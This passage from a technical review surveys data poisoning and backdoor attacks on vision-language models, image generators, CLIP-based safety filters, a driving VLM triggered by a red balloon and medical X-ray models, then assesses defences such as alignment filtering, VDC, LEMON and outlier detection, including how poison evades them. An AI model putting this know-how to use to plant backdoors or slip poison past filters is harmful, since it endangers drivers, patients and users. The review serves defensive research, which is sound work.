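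These numbers are much smaller than the thousand or so crude pairs in Shan and colleagues' experiments because the attacker had a much easier job. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker ran the fine-tuning. Their basic attack trained the model only on the poison pairs, 40 times over, so no correctly captioned pictures of cats counteracted the error. The attack is a realistic threat to someone who downloads a finished generator from a stranger, but the experiment doesn't show that 20 pictures on a website could corrupt a large company's model.

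The attack also had side effects that could expose it. After the researchers poisoned "cat", prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes also produced pictures that resembled the meme. For Happy Merchant, 20 poison pairs raised the model's FID on ordinary prompts from 40.4 to 91.9, a large loss of quality. The damage was greater for subjects that the model drew more like cats, much as poisoning "dog" with Nightshade spoiled "husky".

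But a careful attacker can reduce these side effects. When the researchers added one correctly captioned picture of a dog, prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes produced normal pictures again, and the FID fell to 49.4. The cat prompt still produced the meme. A service that tested only a few unrelated prompts could miss the attack.

Prompts that already produce something like the unwanted picture also seem easier to corrupt. With five poison pairs, pictures for "cartoon frog" were 85 percent similar to Pepe the Frog, compared with 49 percent for "dog". This supports the guess that "toy gun" would be easier to turn into a real pistol than "toy", although pistols vary in appearance much more than a meme does.

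The attack also worked with sexual images, so it isn't limited to memes. A generator that draws an ordinary pistol for "toy" would usually do less direct harm than one that shows people hateful or sexual pictures they didn't ask for. But the pistol could still be a serious problem in a children's app, or if someone used the picture to train another model.

### What a poisoned filter might let through

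One simple kind of safety filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of unwanted concepts and blocks the image if its similarity to any of them exceeds a limit. Another kind uses a small classifier trained on the CLIP embeddings of images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Both depend on the encoder to map images of dangerous objects to embeddings that trigger the filter.

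The closest measurement comes from Carlini and colleagues, who tested the opposite error by using false captions to make a CLIP-based filter block harmless pictures. Their test shows that poisoned training data can change a filter's decisions, but not that an attacker could make the filter pass dangerous pictures just as easily.

A filter might still recognise a pistol after CLIP learned to associate it with toys. Suppose a pistol's similarity score is normally 0.30 for "gun" and 0.20 for "toy", and poisoning raises the "toy" score to 0.32. A filter that picks the closest label would now choose "toy", but one that blocks anything scoring above 0.25 for "gun" would still block the picture unless the "gun" score also fell to 0.25 or lower. Yang and colleagues' sheep attack barely affected ordinary searches on average, so a false association doesn't have to erase the true one, although the effect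 could have been larger for aeroplanes.

A classifier trained on top of CLIP could be safer if its training examples included correctly labelled pistols. The classifier could learn where the poisoned encoder now puts pistols, if they remained distinguishable from toys. This probably wouldn't protect against an attack on one particular photograph, since correct labels for other pictures didn't fix this kind of error in Carlini and Terzis's test.

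Filters can also miss unsafe pictures without poisoning. Wu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog as safe. They also cite a classifier with more than 90 percent accuracy across five kinds of unsafe images but only 44.19 percent on hateful memes. An attacker who chooses something the filter already misses doesn't need to corrupt the filter.

Training-time attacks can also weaken a VLM's own refusals. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) lists bypassed safety rules among the known results of these attacks.

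### The red balloon

Some experimental driving systems use a VLM to choose a general action, such as slowing down, and conventional software to turn that choice into steering and braking. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), Ni, Ye and colleagues planted a backdoor in such a VLM with an attack called BadVLMDriver. An ordinary object in the street triggers the backdoor.

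The researchers began with 3,000 photographs from a car's front camera and used an image editor to add an object such as a balloon or a traffic cone. A clean VLM wrote a sensible response to each edited scene, and a language model then replaced the recommended action with a dangerous one. For example, "slow down" might become "accelerate suddenly". The false text in these pairs is a dangerous instruction rather than a wrong name for the object.

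They then fine-tuned the VLM on each edited photograph along with the original, which was paired with a normal answer. These pairs taught the model that its answer should depend on the balloon. When the researchers left out the originals, the poisoned model recommended the dangerous action in nearly every scene, with or without the trigger, so any basic test would have revealed the problem.

The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. In a larger test on edited road scenes, with two models and five kinds of trigger object, the models gave dangerous responses in 57 to 90 percent of scenes with the trigger. For LLaVA-1.5 with the balloon trigger, the rate was about 1 percent in scenes without the balloon. That model also scored almost the same as before on general tests of image understanding.

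An everyday trigger makes the attack harder to control but potentially more dangerous. Any child with a red balloon could set it off, even when the attacker isn't there.

But the attacker in this study supplied the model and controlled its training, which takes far more access than planting pairs on the web. Ni and colleagues also tested only written recommendations, without connecting the VLM to a real or simulated car, so the experiment can't show how often the rest of a driving system would follow the bad advice. Later work has tried other triggers, such as the reflections in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

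In one test, further training on 3,000 clean examples cut the success rate of the football-trigger backdoor to nearly zero. The researchers consider this impractical for a company that buys a finished model to avoid training its own. That seems too pessimistic, since 3,000 examples is a modest number for a carmaker, although a real backdoor might be harder to remove.

### Chest X-rays with flipped labels

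A false label can spread further in some medical models than in ordinary CLIP. MedCLIP learns from chest X-rays and reports that don't have to come from the same patient. If an X-ray and a report have matching diagnosis labels, the training program treats them as a match. For X-ray i with label vector l_i and report j with label vector m_j, the strength of the match is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{l_i\cdot m_j}{\lVert l_i\rVert\,\lVert m_j\rVert}$$

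Suppose someone changes an X-ray's label from pneumonia to normal, and 16 of the 32 reports in a training batch describe normal lungs. The X-ray then matches all 16, whereas an ordinary mismatched pair in CLIP has only one false caption.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, used this to plant backdoors in MedCLIP. In their BadMatch attack, they flipped the labels of some X-rays and added a trigger, either a small square or a faint change spread over the image. They tested the model on COVIDX, a set of X-rays labelled for COVID-19, and RSNA, a set labelled for pneumonia. The table gives the share of triggered X-rays that received the attacker's chosen label:

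| Test set | Trigger | ResNet encoder | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX | Square | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| COVIDX | Faint change | 91.0% | 100% |
| RSNA | Square | 50.8% | 34.4% |
| RSNA | Faint change | 91.6% | 99.9% |

The square did not work convincingly on RSNA. The test had two equally common labels, so random guessing would give the attacker's label about half the time. The researchers had placed the black square in a dark corner of those images, where the model may have had trouble detecting it.

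The amount of poison is also unclear. The abstract reports that 0.05 percent of the data was enough for a stronger version of the attack, but the conclusion gives 5 percent, and an appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2. The algorithm uses this number as the probability of poisoning each image, so the real range was probably 5 to 20 percent. The 98 percent results would then have come from poisoning 20 percent of the data. That much poison is plausible if an attacker fine-tunes a model and republishes it, but much less so if the attacker must slip false labels into a hospital's data.

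Jin and colleagues note that medical images often carry markings that look like triggers, and medical datasets often contain wrong labels. If the same marking repeatedly appeared with the same wrong diagnosis, a model could learn a backdoor by accident, as may have happened with the birthday cake. They did not measure how often this happens.

An attacker can also feed false reports to a medical model after training. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks on the documents that a model retrieves while answering, so cleaning the training set would not stop them. In one example, the attacker rewrites a normal chest X-ray report to include a mildly enlarged heart and other abnormalities.

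Medical VLMs already make serious mistakes without poisoning. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that five of six leading models invented abnormalities when shown a normal chest X-ray, with almost complete confidence. It warns that an invented collapsed lung could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, and that a missed collection of fluid could delay drainage, though it observed neither outcome. With error rates this high, a hospital might mistake deliberate poisoning for ordinary bad performance, and the model's confidence would not help to tell them apart.

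### Finding the error before it does harm

General accuracy tests are a poor safeguard. The models in both *Shadowcast* and *DPOison-VL* performed about as well after poisoning as before on two standard benchmarks, GQA and VizWiz. VizWiz consists of questions from blind people about their own photographs. Blind users are among those with the most to lose from a wrong answer, because they often can't check the picture themselves.

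A developer could do much better by testing the model directly on objects that would be dangerous to misname. A few hundred ordinary pictures of red traffic lights would have exposed the 98 percent error, and pictures of real pistols could expose the hypothetical attack. These tests would miss most backdoors, because the pictures would also have to contain the trigger, and few people would think to test for one like a red balloon that makes a driving model accelerate.

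A separate classifier could catch errors while people are using the model, because it would receive the same ordinary photograph of a pistol but wouldn't have been trained to label pistols as toys. Even a filter that used the same image encoder as the VLM might work after a *Shadowcast* attack, because that attack leaves the encoder unchanged. Such a filter would be much less useful if the attacker had poisoned the encoder.

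The second model also needs different training data, or at least labels from a different source. *CheXPoT* (2026) uses an image classifier to check X-ray reports written by a VLM. It trains the classifier on CheXpert Plus, a public set of 223,462 image-report pairs, with disease labels that a program extracts from the reports. This could catch many of the VLM's invented findings. But if someone had planted false reports in that set, the classifier would learn from labels extracted from them. If the VLM had trained on the same reports, both models could make the same mistake, and the check would miss it.

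In a car, other sensors would provide a more independent check. Radar or lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian without identifying the balloon in that person's hand. An emergency braking system that used those measurements, and that the VLM could not override, should prevent many collisions caused by bad advice. It would help less if the VLM mistook a red light for green at an empty crossing, because there might be no obstacle to detect until another car arrived. A map of traffic lights wouldn't show which colour was lit, so the car would need a second camera system with separate training, or a signal from the traffic light itself.

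For image generators, Wu and colleagues suggest checking each finished picture against known hateful memes, training a classifier to recognise them, and collecting reports from users. When a report reveals a corrupted prompt, the developer can retrain the model on correct pictures for it. If the developer checks the output, they don't need to guess which prompt the attacker chose. But someone has to keep the list of memes up to date, and a user may see a harmful picture before anyone reports it.

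Human review works best when the reviewer looks at the picture before reading the model's answer. A person would easily notice a red light called green, but might accept a fluent explanation of an unfamiliar warning light. Reviewers need to know what hateful memes mean, and they need training to read X-rays. Pistols are difficult because some toy guns look so realistic that a photograph can't show whether they are real. A cautious system should treat such an object as a real gun until someone has checked it.

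## Finding mismatches by comparing an image with its own caption

A developer can look for false captions before training by checking how well each caption fits its image. The usual measure is the alignment score, which is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and its caption. Discarding pairs with low scores is the most common way to remove bad captions from web data, according to *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025). Developers adopted this filter to remove useless alt text, but it also catches crude poison, because a photograph of a cat usually scores lower with a caption about a dog than with one about a cat.

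### The score and the threshold

For an image embedding u and a caption embedding v, the alignment score is their cosine similarity:

$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a cat photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the caption "a cat asleep on a rug" has (0.25, 0.2, 0.95). Both embeddings have a length of about 1, so the score is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.32. If the caption "a dog asleep on a rug" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1, 0.97), it scores 0.22 with the same photograph. A filter with a threshold of 0.28 keeps the pair with the cat caption and discards the one with the dog caption.

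Even good pairs score far below 1, because CLIP's training only requires the right caption to score higher than the others in the batch. Dataset builders therefore have to choose a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The DataComp team kept the best-scoring 30 percent of its 12.8 billion pairs. This put the threshold at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a score means little without knowing which model produced it.

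These thresholds remove most of the data. LAION-5B had about 50 billion pairs before this step and fewer than 6 billion after it. The teams chose the thresholds because models trained on the surviving pairs did well on standard tests such as ImageNet, and did not tune the thresholds against attackers.

The maintainers of a list of links compute the scores from the pictures that are online when they run the check. If someone later buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, the published list still contains pairs that passed with the old ones, so anyone who downloads the pictures has to compute the scores again.

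### Crude poison and Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested alignment filtering on both of their attacks, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean LAION pairs. The filter caught 89 percent of the images from the cruder attack but only 47 percent of the Nightshade images, whose hidden changes make a dog look like a cat to a generator's image encoder. Removing the flagged Nightshade images lowered that attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

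The filter misses many of these images because the changes mostly don't affect CLIP, which still matches the altered picture of a dog with a caption that says "dog". The researchers suspect that CLIP and the generator's image encoder rely on different features, because the encoder has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the picture, while CLIP only has to match pictures with texts. They suggest that a developer could build an alignment model that responds to the same changes as the generator, but did not try it.

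A filter with recall r leaves a fraction 1 − r of the poison, so an attacker has to plant 1/(1 − r) times as much to leave the same amount. At 89 percent recall, that is about nine times as much. In the small new generator, 500 crude pairs corrupted a word 77 percent of the time, and an attacker would have to plant about 4,500 to leave that many. At 47 percent recall, the attacker needs less than twice as much, or about 190 Nightshade images to leave 100. The filter is therefore a substantial obstacle to crude attacks on generators and a minor one to Nightshade. It would also do little to stop the attack on a single photograph in CLIP, where three false captions worked about 40 percent of the time, because planting 27 captions would leave about three.

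This estimate assumes that the surviving pairs are as harmful as the ones removed. Even a small remainder can keep an attack effective. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) caught 91 percent of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, the attack that works through captions. After removal of only the poison it caught, the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time. Removing all the poison lowered that to 1.6 percent.

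### Training loss, word counts and gradients

Shan and colleagues also tried three filters that don't compare the picture with its caption directly. They planted 300 Nightshade images for each attacked concept and assumed that the developer knew how the attack worked.

The first filter removes pairs with an unusually high training loss, which the developer measures with a clean, already trained generator. A poison pair has to produce a large error to change the model much, but many honest pairs also have a high loss because web data is so varied. At a 10 percent false positive rate, the filter caught only 47 percent of the poison. An average of 159 poison images remained, enough that the attack's success rate fell by less than 5 points. Wu and colleagues' loss filter did about as badly against pictures altered to mislead captioning models.

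The researchers expect that deleting every high-loss pair would also noticeably hurt the generator, because it would remove unusual clean pictures, which help a model most with unusual prompts.

Another approach is to look for sudden increases in how often a word appears in the captions. To measure normal variation, the researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19 percent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 percent between the two samples. The 300 poison pairs changed the frequency by less than 30 percent for over 91 percent of the attacked concepts.

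Random sampling alone can explain variation of this size. If a word appears about n times in each sample, the two counts typically differ by about √(2n). For a word that appears 22 times, this is between 6 and 7, or about 30 percent. Counts of common words vary proportionally less, but 300 extra captions also make less difference to them. The check should work better against someone who plants hundreds of pairs for a very rare word. If a word normally appears in 50 captions, 300 more would increase its count sevenfold. But a news event could cause a similar increase, and counting words is useless against an attacker who buys expired domains, because the captions don't change.

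The last filter uses gradients, the changes that each pair would make to the model's weights during training. The researchers used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever falls outside it. It caught less than 32 percent of the poison at a 10 percent false positive rate, even though poison made up a full 1 percent of the data. They don't explain this result in detail, but the variety of clean web data is probably again part of the reason. Poison pairs may also be hard to find this way because they push the model in similar directions, so they form a small group rather than isolated outliers.

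### Why 91 percent precision can mean almost nothing

Shan and colleagues also report that alignment filtering had 91 percent precision on crude poison, meaning that 91 percent of the pairs it flagged were poison. This sounds as though a developer could trust nearly every alarm. But precision depends on how much poison the test data contains. With recall r, false positive rate f and a poison share of π, it is

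$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

With r = 0.89 and f = 0.10, a precision of 0.91 requires π to be about 0.53, so slightly more than half of the test set must have been poison. Testing a detector on such a mixture is fine, but the resulting precision does not apply to web data.

Suppose 1 million pairs include 100 poison pairs. The same filter would remove 89 of them along with 99,990 clean pairs, so fewer than one in a thousand of the removed pairs would be poison.

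| Share of poison in the data | Precision at 89% recall and a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 53% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% |

To reach 91 percent precision on the million pairs, the filter could wrongly flag only about nine clean ones, a false positive rate of roughly 0.001 percent.

DataComp already discards 70 percent of its data, so losing 100,000 pairs in a million to remove 89 poison pairs would matter little there. But someone investigating an attack would have to check more than 1,100 flagged pairs, on average, to find one poison pair. Many of the others would also have bad captions, but by accident.

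### Asking a model whether the text is true

A vision-language model (VLM) can give a more careful comparison than a single similarity score. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a VLM to answer several questions about each picture, then compared the answers with the picture's label.

For each label, ChatGPT first writes questions whose answer should be "yes" if the label is right. For "airplane", one might be "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?" The program adds two general requests, such as one for a brief description. A VLM called InstructBLIP then responds to all of them about the picture. Finally, the program checks the yes-or-no answers, and ChatGPT judges whether the descriptions fit the label. If fewer than half of the answers agree with the label, the program discards the picture.

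The researchers tested this on ordinary classification datasets into which they had planted six kinds of backdoor. Each poison picture carried a trigger and a false label. For comparison, they also tried a plain CLIP filter with a threshold of 0.2:

| Pictures | CLIP recall | CLIP false positives | VDC recall | VDC false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pictures in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 28–52% | 2.0% | 99.9% | 2.8% |
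| 100 ImageNet categories | 70–82% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 breeds of dog | 4–13% | 3.2% | 98.7% | 4.1% |

A CLIP score barely distinguishes a correct dog breed from a wrong one, since either way the picture shows a dog and the label is a dog breed. Questions about the features of a particular breed distinguish them much better. For the same reason, a pistol captioned as a toy gun might score well enough to pass a CLIP filter.

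VDC also detected consistent errors, the kind an attacker would plant. The researchers relabelled 40 percent of the ImageNet pictures, either at random or by giving each one the name of the next category on the list. VDC caught 95 percent of the random errors and 92 percent of the consistent ones. CORES, an older method that learns to recognise bad labels while training on them, caught 77 percent of the random errors but only 0.05 percent of the consistent ones. A method that trains on the corrupted data can learn a consistent error as a rule, whereas VDC uses models trained on other data.

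Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find clean-label poison, where the text accurately describes the image. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 method, MFBD, that also uses pretrained vision-language models to find text that doesn't match the image. Any method that relies on such mismatches would have trouble with clean-label poison.

### From labels to captions

Results on class labels turn out to be a poor guide to captions. Li and colleagues ran CLIP filtering and VDC against 19 attacks on models that learn from images and text, including these four:

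| Attack | CLIP recall | CLIP false positives | VDC recall | VDC false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False captions for chosen pictures | 100% | 4.8% | 32% | 31% |
| Patch backdoor | 97% | 4.6% | 98% | 31% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 94% | 4.1% | 94% | 31% |
| *Shadowcast* | 0% | 5.2% | 14% | 23% |
| Average of all 19 | 37% | 4.6% | 47% | 23% |

CLIP filtering worked very well against visible mismatches but did not help against *Shadowcast*, which pairs accurate captions with subtly altered pictures. On the first attack, VDC flagged 32 percent of the poisoned pairs and 31 percent of the others, which is about as good as deleting pairs at random. Against BadCLIP++, a newer backdoor attack, VDC caught 90 percent of the poisoned pairs, while CLIP filtering caught 26 percent.

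The high false positive rates probably come from the captions. An airplane is easy to recognize in a picture, but a web caption may name a person, a town or a wedding that nobody could confirm from the picture. InstructBLIP gives wrong answers to questions about these details even when the caption is true. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival filter, which compares each pair with its neighbours, so they had less reason to adapt VDC to captions. A stronger VLM, with questions only about visible things, might do much better.

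The method also takes more computation with captions than with labels. For the 50,000 training pictures in the ImageNet test, ChatGPT wrote only 600 questions, six for each of the 100 labels. The VLM then gave eight answers per picture, or 400,000 in total, and ChatGPT judged 100,000 descriptions. When every picture has its own caption, each pair needs its own questions, so a million pairs would require 6 million questions, 8 million answers and 2 million judgements.

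Newer models make this more practical than it sounds. At the speed of *GPIC*'s captioner, 8 million answers would take around 120 hours of GPU time, and yes-or-no answers should be quicker than full captions. At the same speed, DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs would take about 1.5 million hours, so a developer would want to discard most of the pool with a faster filter first.

A developer who has enough compute to run a VLM on every picture can also have it write a new caption, in one pass instead of eight, making the old one irrelevant. Checking captions makes more sense for someone who wants to keep the web text, perhaps because it names people and places that a captioner wouldn't recognise, or who wants to know which websites supply false captions.

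### When the filter has learned the same mistake

An alignment filter is also trained on captioned pictures, so it may have learned the false association it is supposed to catch. In the earlier example, poisoning might raise the false caption's score from 0.22 to 0.30, enough for the pair to pass. Every dataset cleaned with that filter could then contain the same poison, and models trained on those datasets could learn the false association too.

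Many datasets have depended on the same filter, OpenAI's CLIP. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) points out that LAION-5B and DataComp-1B both relied on it. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't search it for poison. There is no evidence that anyone poisoned it, but an error in CLIP could have affected both datasets and the many models trained on them.

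Fang and colleagues measured how sensitive a filter is to ordinary bad data. They began with 10 million fairly clean pairs from Conceptual 12M and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web pairs. They trained a CLIP model on each mixture, used it to filter a separate pool of 128 million pairs, and trained a new model on what remained. As the share of unfiltered data grew, the filters' accuracy on ImageNet declined steadily, but even a small share was enough to make the pairs they selected only slightly better than an unfiltered pool.

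The researchers call these training sets "poisoned", but they mean ordinary noise, not an attack. A few hundred planted pairs probably wouldn't damage a filter's general quality this way. An attacker poses a narrower danger, because the filter might work well on everything except the one false association the attacker planted. No study here has tested that directly.

The experiment shows that accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor basis for choosing a filter. One CLIP model that was about 30 percent less accurate than OpenAI's on ImageNet worked just as well for filtering. A developer could instead test a filter on deliberately mismatched pairs, especially for subjects where a wrong name would be dangerous.

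Cleaner training data is the more basic remedy. Fang and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. This makes crude poison much less likely, though human checking wouldn't reveal hidden changes to the images. The filter also wasn't fully independent, because they started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP. Switching to a VLM doesn't guarantee independence either, since many VLMs reuse an image encoder from CLIP or its successor SigLIP.

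### Which honest pairs the filter discards

A filter removes some kinds of clean pairs more often than others. Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to a smaller version of its pool, with 12.8 million pairs, and compared the pairs it kept with the pairs it removed.

Pairs with English captions passed much more often than others. They made up 35.5 percent of a random sample, and 48 percent of them passed, compared with 30 percent of all pairs. It follows that only about 20 percent of pairs with captions in other languages passed, and that filtering raised the English share to roughly 57 percent. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text. But pictures from websites in non-Western countries also tended to pass less often, and some of that gap remained among English captions alone.

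The filter also removed captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words. To compare the people in the pictures, the researchers ran Amazon's face recognition software on 100,000 images and kept the 11,000 with exactly one face. The software labeled 42 percent more faces male than female before filtering, and 64 percent more afterwards. Pictures of older women passed the filter less often than pictures of older men, but among people under 20, pictures of females passed more often.

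These comparisons don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. The researchers had to guess people's identities from words and faces, using tools that make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Some of the websites may also have worse alt text, which would justify removing more of their pairs. Even so, the filtering leaves a model with fewer training examples of groups that were already rare in the pool.

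This loss can also make poisoning easier. Shan and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed to corrupt a word in a new generator falls in proportion to the number of related clean pairs. If a subject has 1,000 clean pairs and the filter keeps 200, an attacker whose pairs pass the filter would need about a fifth as much poison. The attacker's pairs may be more likely to pass than clean ones, because an attacker can choose plain captions and clear pictures of a single subject. Such pairs resemble those on stock photo sites, which passed this filter more often than pairs from any other kind of website.

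Setting a separate threshold for each language, or scoring captions with a model trained on many languages, should keep the filter from discarding some correctly matched pairs. Doing the same for every rare subject would be harder, because a developer would first have to know which subjects the filter handles badly.

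## Finding coordinated poison by comparing each pair with its neighbours

An alignment filter checks one image-text pair at a time, so it can't detect a pattern that only appears across pairs, such as 300 different photographs that share the same small patch and have captions about bananas. Finding that pattern requires comparing pairs with one another.

### Similar pictures should have similar captions

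LEMON, which Zhang and colleagues designed to find wrong captions, starts with the distance between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and its caption, which is one minus the alignment score. It then finds the most similar pictures in the dataset and measures how far their captions are from this picture's caption. It also does the reverse, finding the most similar captions and measuring how far their pictures are from this picture. A higher total means that the caption is more likely to be wrong:

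$$s=d(x,y)+\beta\,s_n+\gamma\,s_m$$

$$s_n=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(y,y_j)\;e^{-\tau_1 d(x,x_j)}\;e^{-\tau_2 d(x_j,y_j)}$$

Here x is the picture, y is its caption, and x_j and y_j are the jth most similar picture and its caption. The first exponential gives less weight to less similar neighbours, and the second gives less weight to neighbours whose own captions fit badly. The term s_m has the same form with pictures and captions exchanged, and β and γ set how much the neighbours count.

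In the researchers' example, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". Suppose the photograph's CLIP distance is 0.78 from this caption and 0.70 from a true one. The pictures most similar to the photograph show trains, and their captions are 0.5 from the false caption and 0.2 from the true one. The captions most similar to the false one belong to pictures of planes, which are 0.5 from the photograph, while those most similar to the true one belong to pictures of trains, which are 0.2 from it. With the researchers' standard settings, the false pair scores about 0.93 and the true pair 0.76, so including the neighbours roughly doubles the difference, from 0.08 to 0.17.

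Zhang and colleagues tested the method on captions by swapping 40 percent of them in four datasets. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad pair scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50 percent for guessing.

| Dataset | CLIP distance alone | LEMON, standard settings | LEMON, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
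| MS COCO (photographs) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| MM-IMDb (film posters and plots) | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays and reports) | 64.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

The gains are small, and with standard settings LEMON did worse than the plain CLIP distance on three of the four datasets. Tuning requires a sample of pairs already marked right or wrong, though a few hundred were enough.

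LEMON looked better than CLIP distance in a blind check of real errors. The researchers inspected the 200 most suspicious pairs from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. In Flickr30k, 41 percent of the pairs LEMON chose were mismatched, compared with 32.5 percent for CLIP distance. In MS COCO, the figures were 25.5 and 19.5 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, but LEMON also did better on the two sets of labelled pictures in the same check.

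Better detection did little to improve the models trained on the filtered data. Captioning models trained on MS COCO did almost equally well with either filter, and both did clearly better than a model trained on the unfiltered data. On Conceptual Captions, the researchers kept the million best pairs according to each filter and trained CLIP models on them. The model trained on LEMON's selection did slightly better on average, but training on all 2.9 million pairs worked better than either selection.

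Most of the pairs in the blind check had correct labels or captions, even though they were the most suspicious in their datasets. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can flag rare concepts, uncommon languages and dialects, and pictures of minority groups. They recommend using it to choose pairs for an expert to review, not to delete pairs automatically.

### False captions that make one another look normal

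LEMON works best when errors are scattered. Zhang and colleagues tested it on swapped captions and on labelling errors made by people or websites, but not on planted poison. They prove that the neighbours give a better-than-random signal under fairly mild conditions, but they assume that bad pairs make up the same share of every pair's neighbours. An attacker who puts many false captions on one subject breaks that assumption.

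Suppose the attacker plants enough photographs of trains with captions about planes to fill all 30 places in each list of neighbours. The photographs most similar to a poisoned train now have captions about planes, and the most similar captions belong to photographs of trains. If those neighbouring captions are at a distance of 0.1 from the poisoned pair's caption, and those neighbouring photographs at 0.2 from its photograph, the false pair's score falls from 0.93 to about 0.81, not far above the 0.76 of a true pair. The penalty for badly fitting neighbours reduces their influence by only about a third in this example, so it does not prevent the drop. An attacker could fill the lists more easily for a rare subject than for trains.

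A similar problem arises when the filter uses a model trained on the suspect data. For the X-rays, training CLIP from scratch on the data with swapped reports raised LEMON's score from 70.4 to 77.2 percent because the new model suited X-rays better. This worked because the errors were varied enough for the model to still learn the correct associations. If every X-ray of one disease had the same wrong report, the model might learn the error and treat those pairs as good matches.

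### Poison in empty regions

Huang and colleagues also train a CLIP model on the suspect data, but they benefit when it learns the backdoor. Their method looks for pictures whose embeddings are unusually isolated. The main score is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

N_k(q) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of picture q, and d_k is the distance from a point to its own kth nearest neighbour. Suppose k is 2 and a picture's second-nearest neighbour is 0.6 away, so its d_k is 0.6. If its two nearest neighbours have d_k values of 0.2 and 0.3, its score is the average of 0.6/0.2 and 0.6/0.3, or 2.5. A picture in an evenly crowded region scores about 1.

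The researchers also used a variant, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), which raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points grows with distance from the neighbour. If that power is 2 for both neighbours, the same picture scores (3² + 2²)/2 = 6.5.

Rare poison stands out because training pulls all the pictures with the trigger toward the same false captions, into a small group far from other pictures. The detector compares each picture only with a random batch of pairs, which splits up this group. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, a given poison picture has about a 90 percent chance of being the only one in a batch of 1,024 pairs. Its nearest neighbours are then clean pictures, which are far from it but have much closer neighbours of their own.

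This method stops working when there is too much poison, because enough of a poison picture's neighbours are then also poison. With k set to 16, SLOF's AUC for the patch backdoor stayed above 99.8 percent at poison rates up to 5 percent, then fell to 63 percent at a rate of 10 percent. Raising k to 256 restored it to 99.99 percent. An outsider is very unlikely to control 10 percent of a web dataset.

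The results varied with the trigger and the image encoder. The last two columns of this table give the share of clean pairs that the detector would wrongly flag if it caught 95 percent of the poison:

| Poison | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, vision transformer | False positives, ResNet-50 | False positives, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.86% | 96.42% | 0.25% | 22.91% |
| Slight warping | 99.85% | 96.59% | 0.30% | 22.06% |
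| Faint Hello Kitty overlay | 99.88% | 88.43% | 0.03% | 62.72% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.74% | 86.16% | 4.36% | 56.07% |
| Patch with correct captions | 97.10% | 71.48% | 11.23% | 79.08% |
| One photograph with many false captions | 99.96% | 98.51% | 0.06% | 5.72% |

With the transformer, the AUC was 96 percent, but catching 95 percent of the patched pictures meant discarding more than a fifth of the clean data. Even at ResNet-50's false positive rate of 0.25 percent, the method would flag about 5,750 clean pairs in this dataset along with 218 of the 230 poisoned ones.

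Huang and colleagues suggest detecting poison with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. With the transformer, a simpler score, the distance to the 16th neighbour, often helped. For the Hello Kitty overlay, this reduced the false positive rate from 62.72 to 0.07 percent.

The hardest attack to find was the clean-label one, where the attacker added the patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. With the transformer encoder, the detection AUC was 71.48 percent, but the attack succeeded only 19 percent of the time, which makes the low AUC less worrying. On the larger Conceptual 12M dataset, however, a clean-label attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 91.5 percent of the time and was still fairly hard to find, with SLOF reaching an AUC of only 89.73 percent.

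### Removing the outliers and training again

Scoring 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The detector is quick only for a developer who already has a CLIP model trained on the suspect data, because training that model took about 100 hours of GPU time. The 15 minutes also excludes training another model after removing the poison.

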